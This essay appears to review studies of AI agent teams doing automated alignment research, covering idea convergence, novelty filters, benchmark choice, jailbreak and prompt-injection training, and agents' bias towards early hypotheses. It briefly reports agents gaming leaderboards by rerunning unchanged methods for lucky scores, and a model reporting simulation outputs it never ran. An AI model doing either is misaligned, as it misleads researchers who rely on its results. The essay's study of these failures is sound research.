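In these runs every agent on a team received the same proposal. A second experiment, on jailbreaks, tested whether it would help to give each agent a different one. Chen and colleagues compared three types of team, with five agents each:

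- teams with no human idea
- teams in which all five agents shared one human idea, a different one in each run
- teams in which each agent had its own human idea, from a random five of the seven available

They ran each type seven times. To track how varied the ideas were, they sorted every method into one of eight families from the jailbreak literature and computed the entropy over a moving window of eleven methods. The maximum possible entropy was about 3 bits.

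Teams given five different ideas started with more variety than teams given a shared idea, at 1.9 bits against 1.5. Five ideas from five separate families would produce 2.3 bits, so either some of the human ideas belonged to the same family or some agents had already begun to move away from their starting idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the run, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the value for a window of eleven methods when ten belong to one family and one to another.

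Starting with different ideas did not raise the score either. The three types of team had average scores within one another's confidence intervals throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

This experiment is better evidence of convergence than the main runs because the same thing happened in 21 teams. It also suggests that seeing results is a second cause. In the April study, Claude's ideas clustered before there were any results. Here the agents started with different ideas and converged as results arrived, although they were instructed to keep returning to the human idea. The exception for a clear winner may have weakened that instruction. Once one family led the ranking, an agent could reasonably decide that its starting idea had had a fair trial, and four attempts may have seemed enough.

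### Requiring novel ideas

Another way to widen a search is to reject familiar ideas. Chen and colleagues reran the work on sycophancy and power seeking with a filter. Before an agent could train anything, a second model searched the web for related work and rated from 1 to 100 how surprising the method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Only methods rated above 60 could go ahead, and a score in the 60s meant a combination that most researchers would not think to try. Agents could submit as many proposals as they liked, but each rejection used up a round.

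The filter produced more unusual winners. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Proposals from experienced researchers were rated 36 and 41, so the agents' winners without the filter were about as surprising as the researchers' ideas.

The researchers then audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it. The agents had not optimised for these audits, so the audits are a better test of whether a method works.

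| | Score without filter | Score with filter | Audit of the filtered method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse than the unfiltered method, and only just safer than the untrained model |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much safer than the unfiltered method |

On sycophancy, the filter raised the score but worsened the audit result. Novelty may have helped the agents find a better way to satisfy the benchmarks without fixing the behaviour. The result could also be chance, because each failure had only one filtered run. In separate experiments on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps between set-ups, and some of those gaps were about as large as the 11 points here.

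For power seeking, the two methods had the same benchmark score, but the audit found that the one from the search that had to avoid familiar ideas was much safer. Preference optimisation had made up 95% of the earlier proposals on power seeking. This result is the best evidence in the study that the agents had narrowed too early, though one run can't show that it would happen again.

### Does breadth matter?

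Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly agents explore does not correlate with how well they perform. During the ten main runs, entropy stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while the best score kept rising.

That comparison is weak evidence about whether breadth matters. The best score so far can only rise or stay the same, so it would rise whether breadth helped, hurt or had no effect. Testing this requires comparing runs that differ in breadth but are otherwise alike.

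Another finding in the report seems to suggest the opposite. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. The report interprets this in an appendix to mean that "the productive part of a run is its exploratory phase", and that the later, more concentrated phase adds only the remaining 20%.

This is weak evidence too. Early attempts nearly always bring the largest gains, because each new record is harder to beat than the last. Suppose 160 methods get scores drawn at random from an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and high ones are rare. The expected best score after n methods is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so after 40 methods it is 76% of its value after 160. That is close to the 0.8 that the agents achieved, even though this example involves no exploration or learning. Average entropy also hardly changed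 during the real runs, so the first quarter was not much more exploratory than the rest.

The jailbreak experiment is a fairer test because the researchers varied the starting breadth. If those runs were about as long as the main jailbreak run, which had 150 methods, the wider start lasted for roughly half of the first quarter of the run. Most of the gains usually come in that quarter, yet the teams with five different ideas did no better. A large benefit from early breadth seems unlikely on this task. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the teams had stayed broad, because none did.

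A benefit might not appear in the score, either. Researchers compared teams only by PGR in the April study and only by benchmark results in the jailbreak experiment. The power-seeking case suggests that two searches can reach the same score with methods of very different quality.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The tasks differed in how much agents stood to gain from trying unfamiliar techniques. On weak-to-strong supervision, the best published method reached only 0.23 after a week of tuning, so an agent that stuck to familiar techniques was probably giving up a lot. Many of the August failures already had published remedies that worked fairly well and that agents could improve step by step, so there was less reason to try another family of techniques. This doesn't explain the sycophancy result, where the favoured technique closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, yet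 only 2% of the proposals used anything else.

Claude Opus 4.8 may also be better than Opus 4.6 at finding a good direction without help. No one ran both models on the same task, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the problem.

I think the type of starting point matters more.

A vague direction such as "use the student's internal representations" contains many possible methods, so one failure doesn't rule it out. A specific idea can lose to the current best method in a single trial, which leaves the agent little reason to keep working on it. Wen and colleagues' development runs fit this explanation, since vague directions worked much better than specific ideas. But the specific ideas came from Claude rather than human researchers and were clustered from the start, so their specificity may not be the only reason they did worse.

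The August agents all began with a shared literature survey that covered general training methods, earlier work on the specific failure, its causes and recent related research. The survey may have given every team some of the variety that assigned directions gave in April, leaving less for human ideas to add. It may also have drawn all five agents towards the same well-documented methods. The jailbreak teams all had the survey, so their results can't separate these two effects.

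The August study also had more replication than the April study. Its finding that human ideas brought no gain comes from 60 runs, plus the comparison of seven teams of each type on jailbreaks. The April finding that directions help comes from one team with directions and one without. Those two teams differed greatly, but the agents shared their findings, so a single agent that found an excellent idea early could have produced much of the difference.

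## How far do the chosen metric and permitted methods decide the result?

The agents in both Anthropic studies could abandon their starting ideas, but they could not change the metric they were trying to improve or the rules about which methods they could use. In the August study, different starting ideas made no visible difference to the final score, but different rules changed it severalfold, and longer searches did not make up for a bad rule.

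### Restricting the methods

Chen and colleagues reran the search for a sycophancy fix on the same small model under three sets of rules. Before the agent could train anything, an automatic check rejected any proposal that broke the rules.

Two of the runs allowed only supervised fine-tuning. In one, the example answers had to come word for word from public datasets, so the agents could only select and mix them. In the other, the agents could build any data they liked, including samples from the model itself. The third run also had free choice of data and added one mechanism, a KL term. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

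D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P comes from a frozen copy of the model and Q from the model in training. Suppose the frozen copy, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 10%. The model in training gets the same question plus the user's claim that the answer is Sydney, and gives Canberra 40% and Sydney 60%. The divergence is 0.79 bits, and training that reduces it teaches the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. Agents could also use the divergence term more simply, to penalise drift from the model's original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

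The table compares these runs with the original one, which had no such limits. The last two columns show the winning method's progress on two of the benchmarks in the combined score. One tests whether the model's feedback on a text shifts with the user's opinion of the text, and the other tests whether the model takes the user's side in a personal dispute.

| Permitted methods | Best combined score | Feedback | Disputes |
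|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The fine-tuning run with free data tried more methods than any other run but came last. Its best score was 2.9% after 150 methods and 4.5% at the end, while the unrestricted run had reached 23.3% after 150. A laboratory that saw only the restricted run might reasonably conclude from more than 150 weak results that sycophancy in small models is very hard to fix, but those results all depended on the same rule.

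Each set of rules had only one run, and scores on sycophancy vary a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues also ran the search with no limits on technique but without one or more of the agents' resources, such as the shared forum or internet access. Those searches and the original run reached between 17.1% and 29.4% after 150 methods, which gives some idea of the variation. The KL run's 18.7% falls inside that range, so its rules may have lowered the score little or not at all. Both runs with fine-tuning alone fall far below the range, so their rules probably did lower the scores. The difference between public and free data is too small to interpret. Chen and colleagues compared these runs only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, without a held-out test or an audit.

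They conclude that the training objective matters more than the data, and that supervised fine-tuning cannot express what the KL term adds, whatever data it uses. The second claim is too strong. Suppose the frozen copy writes many answers to the question without pressure, and the model then trains on all of them with the pressure added. The average loss is

−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The entropy H(P) of the frozen copy's answers does not depend on the model in training, so reducing this loss also reduces the divergence. Agents with free data could therefore have approximated at least this use of the KL term. But they had about half an hour of training per method, and a limited sample of answers contains much less information than the full probabilities. The rule may have made a good method harder to carry out rather than impossible. Either way, the agents did not find a substitute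 for it.

The unrestricted agents could also use activation steering, which changes a model's internal representations while it generates text. About three quarters of their methods used it, typically to push the frozen copy away from sycophancy so that the model in training had better answers to match. Steering was unavailable in the KL run, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Restricting agents to training data does not always do this much damage. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. To keep the experiments cheap, they let it create training data but not new training methods. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The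 early version was much more capable than the model in the sycophancy runs and had already received some alignment training, so good data may have been enough. No one repeated the experiment with free choice of methods, so the effect of the restriction on this result is unknown.

### One benchmark or several

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or a tool's output, hoping the model will follow them. Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not worked on, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The negative figure means that training made the model worse.

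The main prompt-injection team worked on several benchmarks at once and reached a combined score of 79%. Agents of the same kind could therefore find methods that worked across the benchmarks, but the team with only one benchmark had no reason to prefer those methods.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. They proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

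Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on the two jailbreak benchmarks the team had not worked on, and on the share of harmless requests the model still answered. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. That average could hide a real effect, because a model that refuses more requests will do better on jailbreaks and worse on harmless requests. But one score rose and two fell, so at least one jailbreak score fell.

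The result also depended on Chen and colleagues' decision to disqualify methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the disqualified methods closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required level was 58%. Without this check, a model that refuses almost everything would have appeared to be the best fix for jailbreaks. Flip rate has a similar weakness, because a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

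The problem also occurs outside alignment research. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested tools that automatically improve an AI agent's set-up. Changes made by one of them, GEPA, greatly improved results on an initial set of tasks, but helped little or did harm when the researchers added new ones. A narrow metric can mislead a search even when every agent follows the rules, although agents in alignment studies have also sometimes raised their scores by cheating.

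### What the geometric mean changes

Researchers who use several benchmarks still have to choose how to combine the scores. With an ordinary average, a method can make up for failure on one benchmark by doing very well on another. The geometric mean used in the August study makes that much harder.

Suppose a method has closed 60%, 60% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks. Its geometric mean is 15.3%. Raising the weakest result by one percentage point increases the score to 19.3%, while raising one of the others by a point increases it only to 15.4%. An ordinary average would rise by a third of a point in both cases. Agents that optimize a geometric mean therefore have a strong reason to work on the benchmark where their method does worst, and to look for another technique if the current one cannot improve that result.

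The researchers' choice of average, made before any agent started, also affects how large the differences in the sycophancy table look. On the table's two benchmarks, the ordinary average is 21% for fine-tuning on public data and 51% for the unrestricted run, a ratio of 2.4. The geometric means are 8% and 47%, a ratio of 6. Fine-tuning did worse under both measures.

The geometric mean can also hide a promising idea, because one benchmark without progress makes the whole score zero. The agents could partly work around this, because they saw the result for each benchmark and could try to improve the weak one. The people who wrote proposals had only one attempt. On three of the seven failures they worked on, no human proposal both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero.

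The scoring rule also influenced which methods people proposed. The best human proposal on deception avoided preference optimisation partly because harm on any one benchmark would have reduced the total score to zero. This was sensible under the scoring rule, but it ruled out a family of methods before the first experiment.

With ten failures at once, a zero becomes much more likely. For two week-long runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore used

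score = (k / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

where k is the number of failures that a method improves and each c is the share of the gap it closes on one of them. A method that closes 40% of the gap on five failures and nothing on the others scores 20%. A failure that gets worse counts the same as one that stays put, so the researchers added a separate check for significant harm.

They also kept a strict limit on refusals, which affected the result more than further searching did in these runs. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6%, and the last 41 submissions did not improve on it. The best method overall scored 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten failures, but it exceeded the limit because the model refused harmless requests more often. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best permitted method 80 hours before the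 end, and another 112 submissions failed to beat it. The limit was reasonable, but a team with a slightly looser one would have ended the week with a different method and a higher score.

### Above the middle of the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher benchmark score meant a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked every method that had a positive score and passed the checks on general ability, then picked four from different points in the ranking. They audited each one 100 times with Petri, whose judge gave ratings from 1 to 10, where lower was safer.

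| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods were much safer than the lowest-ranked ones, but the winners were hardly safer than the mid-ranked methods. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the mid-ranked methods, though the difference was within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but left the model less safe than no training.

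Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why safety appeared to stop improving. The benchmarks may have a limit beyond which higher scores no longer mean safer behaviour. The small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour. Or safety may keep improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. On prompt injection, the winner's rating of 2.1 left little room for improvement, since the best possible rating is 1. The deception rating stopped improving while still above 5, so something else must have limited it, perhaps the model or the benchmarks.

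Selection can produce a similar pattern. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes an "overfitting tax": the more attempts a search ranks, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error in its score. Suppose each method's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.1 among 10 methods and by about 1.9 among 160. The larger search still finds a better method in this example, but the winner's score is a less accurate measure of its quality.

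If methods in the upper half of the ranking are about equally safe, an agent that builds only on the top method may drop a dozen others over differences that mean very little. A few audits during the search could show whether these methods are equally safe before the agents put all their effort into one.

### Workflow, model and scale

The April study provides evidence about two other starting commitments, the order in which agents work and the model they work on.

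During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving their agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, plan, write the code, run a quick check that it works, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went into full training before checking it. Agents without the workflow ran a small experiment first and trained in full only if the assumption held. Testing an idea took more resources under the workflow, so fewer ideas were worth testing.

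Wen and colleagues based this finding on many development runs but did not confirm it at full scale. It also doesn't show that all fixed procedures are harmful, since the August agents made large gains even though they had to write up each method and get approval for the code before training. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, found that a more complex strategy did not guarantee better results. One agent, Autoresearch, did well on tasks where small code changes often helped and stalled where most changes failed. The best procedure probably depends on the problem, which is a reason to let agents change it.

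The choice of model can rule out whole families of methods. Wen and colleagues report that ideas using reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. If an agent drops such an idea after a fair test on a 4-billion-parameter model, the result may not apply to the models that laboratories deploy.

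Success on a small model can be just as misleading. One of the leading April methods corrected the weak teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers. It recovered 78% of the performance gap in the original experiments, but gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, in the production test on Claude Sonnet 4. The starting model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they had the model choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. One attempt with one method isn't enough to estimate how often transfer fails.

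The methods transferred better to new subjects, where Anthropic reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

### Where the methods did generalise

Despite the poor single-benchmark results, the main August methods held up well. On all ten failures, the model trained with the top leaderboard method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also applied a leading method for each failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, and the larger models showed similar results. Agents given a metric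 made of several benchmarks can therefore find methods that work beyond those benchmarks.

Some of these tests were harder than others. The held-out test for prompt injection moved to a new setting in which the model used tools. The power-seeking test used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, and the privacy test used another part of a familiar benchmark. Beating an untrained model also doesn't show that the winning method was better than the ones the agents had dropped. The researchers used the held-out results to choose the methods for the audits and larger models, so the audits are cleaner evidence than the held-out results.

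The checks on general ability were also fairly loose. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so every method passed. But if training had no effect on this ability, scores would fall on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Some of the agents' safety gains probably came from trading away instruction-following, a loss the check was too weak to detect.

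These results don't cover several kinds of alignment failure. Some may appear only when an agent works for days, and the August methods trained for half an hour against quick tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Agents might help build the missing tests. They did so in one run by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety group, after reaching the maximum score almost at once. But someone first has to notice that a test is missing. Cotton-Barratt argues that specifying what to measure becomes a higher priority if agents automate experiments before they can do this conceptual work.

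The August study's design made rare failures especially hard to include. To leave room for improvement, Chen and colleagues used a model for a given failure only if it scored below 90% on every relevant benchmark before training. A model that misbehaved in one out of a hundred test cases would have scored about 99%, so no agent would have worked on it.

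## How does an early choice persist and spread during a run?

AI agents often keep an early hypothesis even when later evidence weighs against it, though how often depends heavily on the model and on who supplied the hypothesis. When agents share their work, one agent's early mistake can also influence what the others do. But sharing also helps agents correct mistakes, and agents that share nothing sometimes make the same choice independently.

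### Finding contrary evidence, and using it

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tested only triples that fit that guess, such as 8, 10, 12, would hear "yes" every time and never learn that the guess was wrong.

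Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a version of this task with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. The models mostly tested triples that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, proposed about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted, and it found the rule in 41% of games. When the prompt told it to make each new triple the opposite of the last one in some respect, the ratio rose to about one for every two, and it found the rule in 61% of games.

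Two instructions of this kind raised average success from 42% to 56% across the six models that reasoned before answering. The five models without reasoning gained little from the first instruction and did worse with the second, which asked them to keep track of a rule and its opposite at once. Testing cases that fit the current guess isn't always a mistake, because it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. Reasoning also raised success without making models test cases that didn't fit their guesses more often.

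An agent may also find contrary evidence and carry on regardless. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, updates and so on, and mark which steps drew on which.

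In 68% of the transcripts, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and only 26% show it revising one because a test had refuted it. These figures probably overstate the problem for current research agents, because all three models are more than a year old and an agent that follows a known procedure may have no belief to revise. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of transcripts from procedural tasks, compared with 60% from tasks where they had to work out something hidden. But 60% is still high, even allowing for some errors by the model that did the labelling.

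Models can update probabilities well when asked to. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave each model the starting probabilities of eight invented classes of protein, the chance of each experimental result under each class, and the results so far. It then asked for new probabilities and compared them with the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. The models were far off without reasoning, but with it they came close to the exact answer on simple problems, where Gemma-4-31B put as much probability on the right protein as an ideal reasoner did. On harder problems Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code, and when it couldn't, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run.

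Filbry and colleagues supplied every hypothesis and asked for new probabilities as results came in, whereas a research agent would have to think of doing this itself. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and revising it. So some agents may be able to revise their beliefs but not do it by default. A laboratory could easily test this by requiring the agent to write down a probability for every hypothesis after each experiment.

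### The pull of earlier work

Before each step, an agent usually rereads everything it has written in the session. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks they did well, such as writing a short program, but revealed the requirements one message at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. When the same pieces arrived in a single message, models kept about 95% of their performance. When the pieces were spread over several messages, models tended to guess the missing requirements, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after later messages had contradicted it.

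Newer models still have this problem, but not on every task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on coding. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training small models to answer as if they had received everything at once largely closed the gap.

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, separated the effect of a model's own replies from the effect of receiving information in pieces. They gave six models a video and a series of clues about it. Deleting the models' earlier replies before the final answer raised every model's accuracy, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Planting a wrong guess among the earlier replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although the models could still see the video.

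*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) studied agents that search for documents, a task closer to research. The documents were fictional so that agents couldn't rely on memory. Some agents started with ten steps of fruitless searching inserted into their history, while others started with a history of the same length about irrelevant documents. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the fruitless history than after the irrelevant one. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, fell from 87% to 23.5%.

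Describing the fruitless work as a previous assistant's instead of the agent's own made no detectable difference. An agent that takes over an unproductive approach may therefore have as much trouble abandoning it as one that started it.

In another experiment, the user named a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches turned up fewer documents that contradicted the user. The search tool may have contributed, because it matched keywords and so favoured documents about whichever name the agent typed. MiniMax M2.5 found contrary documents about as often as before, but even after opening one it seemed to adopt the wrong answer 45% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

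Hypotheses the agents wrote themselves had smaller and less consistent effects, so some of this apparent stubbornness may be deference to the user. If so, a wrong framing in an alignment agent's instructions could persist more than its own wrong guess.

How much a bad start matters also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of search agents' failures on the BrowseComp benchmark to a wrong early direction, but only about 6% of their failures on GAIA. In *DeepRewind* (2026), an agent running on the older model GPT-4o had to start from the least plausible of five beliefs, and later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions it had accepted.

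### Research that lasts for days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. Both agents proposed directions close to those the papers took, then rejected them after tests on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

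AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers in dozens of rounds of review, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, so they did not stop exploring because that budget ran out. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a small sample, and the authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them. But the evidence of when the agents abandoned their ideas comes from logs rather than grades.

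The workflow can make an agent cautious too. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over ten weeks and about 100 experiments. After each experiment, the agent kept the change only if it beat the best score so far. This rule amounts to hill-climbing, and most of the agent's ideas were small steps. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule, and the rest to the agent's avoidance of risk after bold ideas had failed and its reliance on familiar papers.

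One early hypothesis produced about 80% of the total gain on a standard image benchmark. The agent then ran dozens of experiments with little progress until the researchers gave it access to the literature and changed several other things at the same time.

Ríos-García and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about workflow. They found that the software around the model accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two general-purpose set-ups, and neither had a rule that discarded every change that did not raise the score. Safdar and Saadeldin had only one run under one rule, so they could not measure the rule's effect directly. Both conclusions may be right for the workflows studied.

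### One noisy trial each

A keep-or-discard rule is risky when scores are noisy. Suppose method A truly scores 0.50 and method B truly scores 0.60, and each trial adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. An agent tries both methods n times and drops the one with the lower average. The chance that it drops B is

Φ(−0.10 / (0.10 × √(2/n))) = Φ(−√(n/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one trial each, the agent loses the better method about 24% of the time. With four trials each, it does so about 8% of the time. The six extra trials save B in roughly 16 cases out of 100, so they are worth running if finding B is worth more than about 37 trials.

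B's chances are worse if the agents try it late. Suppose they have already tried ten variants of A, none of them actually better than the original. The best of those ten scores will average about 0.65 through luck alone, and a single trial of B will fall short of that best score about 68% of the time.

Rerunning an unchanged method inflates the record in the same way. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns made in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, so deliberate reruns probably did little damage there. Legitimate variants of a leading method can raise the score that new methods have to beat just as much, and no monitor would flag them.

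### How choices pass between agents

In the August study, each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, without the long history that misled models in the conversation experiments. The agents still had several records of earlier work.

One way an early choice could persist was through the memory file in which each agent recorded what it had tried and how it had scored. If an agent records a score of 0.48 for an approach without noting that it came from a single noisy trial, it may treat that approach as a failure for the rest of the run.

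The shared literature survey could influence the whole team. Its entries included steps and settings to copy, and agents could add to it during the run. One entry from the sycophancy run gave the steps for self-distillation from a frozen copy of the model. Such an entry makes similar methods easier to try than unlisted techniques, whose details an agent must work out itself. This may have reinforced the dominance of one method family on sycophancy, although an agent added this particular entry only after the run had begun.

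The forum attached code to each result, so agents could extend another agent's method instead of writing their own. Methods became more complex over time on all ten failures, as one would expect if agents kept adding to existing code. The added complexity doesn't seem to explain the higher scores, because among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed.

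The order in which agents see shared material can also affect which answer they adopt. Xiao and Yu changed which of two conflicting documents came first in a list of search results. Putting the misleading one first raised the rate at which nine of ten models adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The searching agents could make only three tool calls, so they had little chance to correct an early mistake. A leaderboard also presents results in a fixed order, but no one has tested whether it has a similar effect.

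### When sharing ends exploration too soon

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates scientists who choose repeatedly between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better, then updates on their own results and those of colleagues in their network. Scientists learn nothing about the new method by using the old one. If the new method is better but early bad luck turns everyone against it, nobody tries it again and the community never discovers its mistake.

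Zollman compared communities in which every scientist saw all the results with communities in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours. He found that the first kind settled on a method faster but more often settled on the worse one.

A small example shows why. Suppose the old method works half the time. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 60%. Five scientists each give a 60% chance that the new method is the better one, and each tries it ten times. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in its favour by

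(0.6 / 0.4)^(s − f)

The odds start at 1.5 to 1, so a scientist who sees four or fewer successes goes back to the old method. Each scientist has about a 17% chance of doing so. If the five keep their results to themselves, the chance that they all give up after this round is about one in 8,000. If they pool their 50 trials, they all reach the same verdict, and that chance rises to about 6%. Pooling makes each scientist less likely to be wrong but makes it more likely that all five are wrong at once.

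Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran Zollman's model under many more settings and found that limited communication helped only in a narrow range of them, where learning was hard because there were few scientists, few trials per round and a small difference between the methods. In the example, if each scientist ran 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results would turn all five against the new method would be about two in a million.

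Alignment agents may or may not fall in the range where Zollman's effect appears. A team of five that gives each method one short training run resembles those cases, because it is small and has little data per idea. But agents would rarely confuse methods that differ enormously, as the fine-tuning runs on sycophancy did from the unrestricted one. The danger is greatest for methods with similar scores. Choosing the wrong one can still matter, since the two power-seeking methods that tied on their benchmarks differed greatly in the audit.

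In Zollman's model, scientists learn about every success and failure in their network. A leaderboard instead draws agents' attention to the highest scores, which are the most likely to be inflated by luck.

### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad et al., 2026) describes a much larger research community, in which 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories shared a server for papers and a chat workspace for twelve weeks. The study also included controlled trials of whether agents should see one another's scores. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents that could see the scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

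This result helps explain why Anthropic's jailbreak teams converged even when they started with five different human ideas. All of those teams had a leaderboard, so the experiment couldn't show whether visible scores contributed to the convergence. The controlled trials suggest that they can. But Maier doesn't report the size of the effect or the final scores of the crowded groups, and crowding around an early leader does no harm if the leader is the best option.

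The wider community had some safeguards against early mistakes, and its agents could give up a hypothesis. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly revised their own claims before their papers came out. Across all the studies, only 22.6% reported support for their main hypothesis. Negative results received as many citations as positive ones once they earned the same credit.

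The agents may have given up some hypotheses too easily. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and an agent that reads only the abstract would have no reason to test for it again. But these errors may not have spread far, since chains of citations between the agents' papers were no deeper than would be expected by chance.

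### The benefits of sharing

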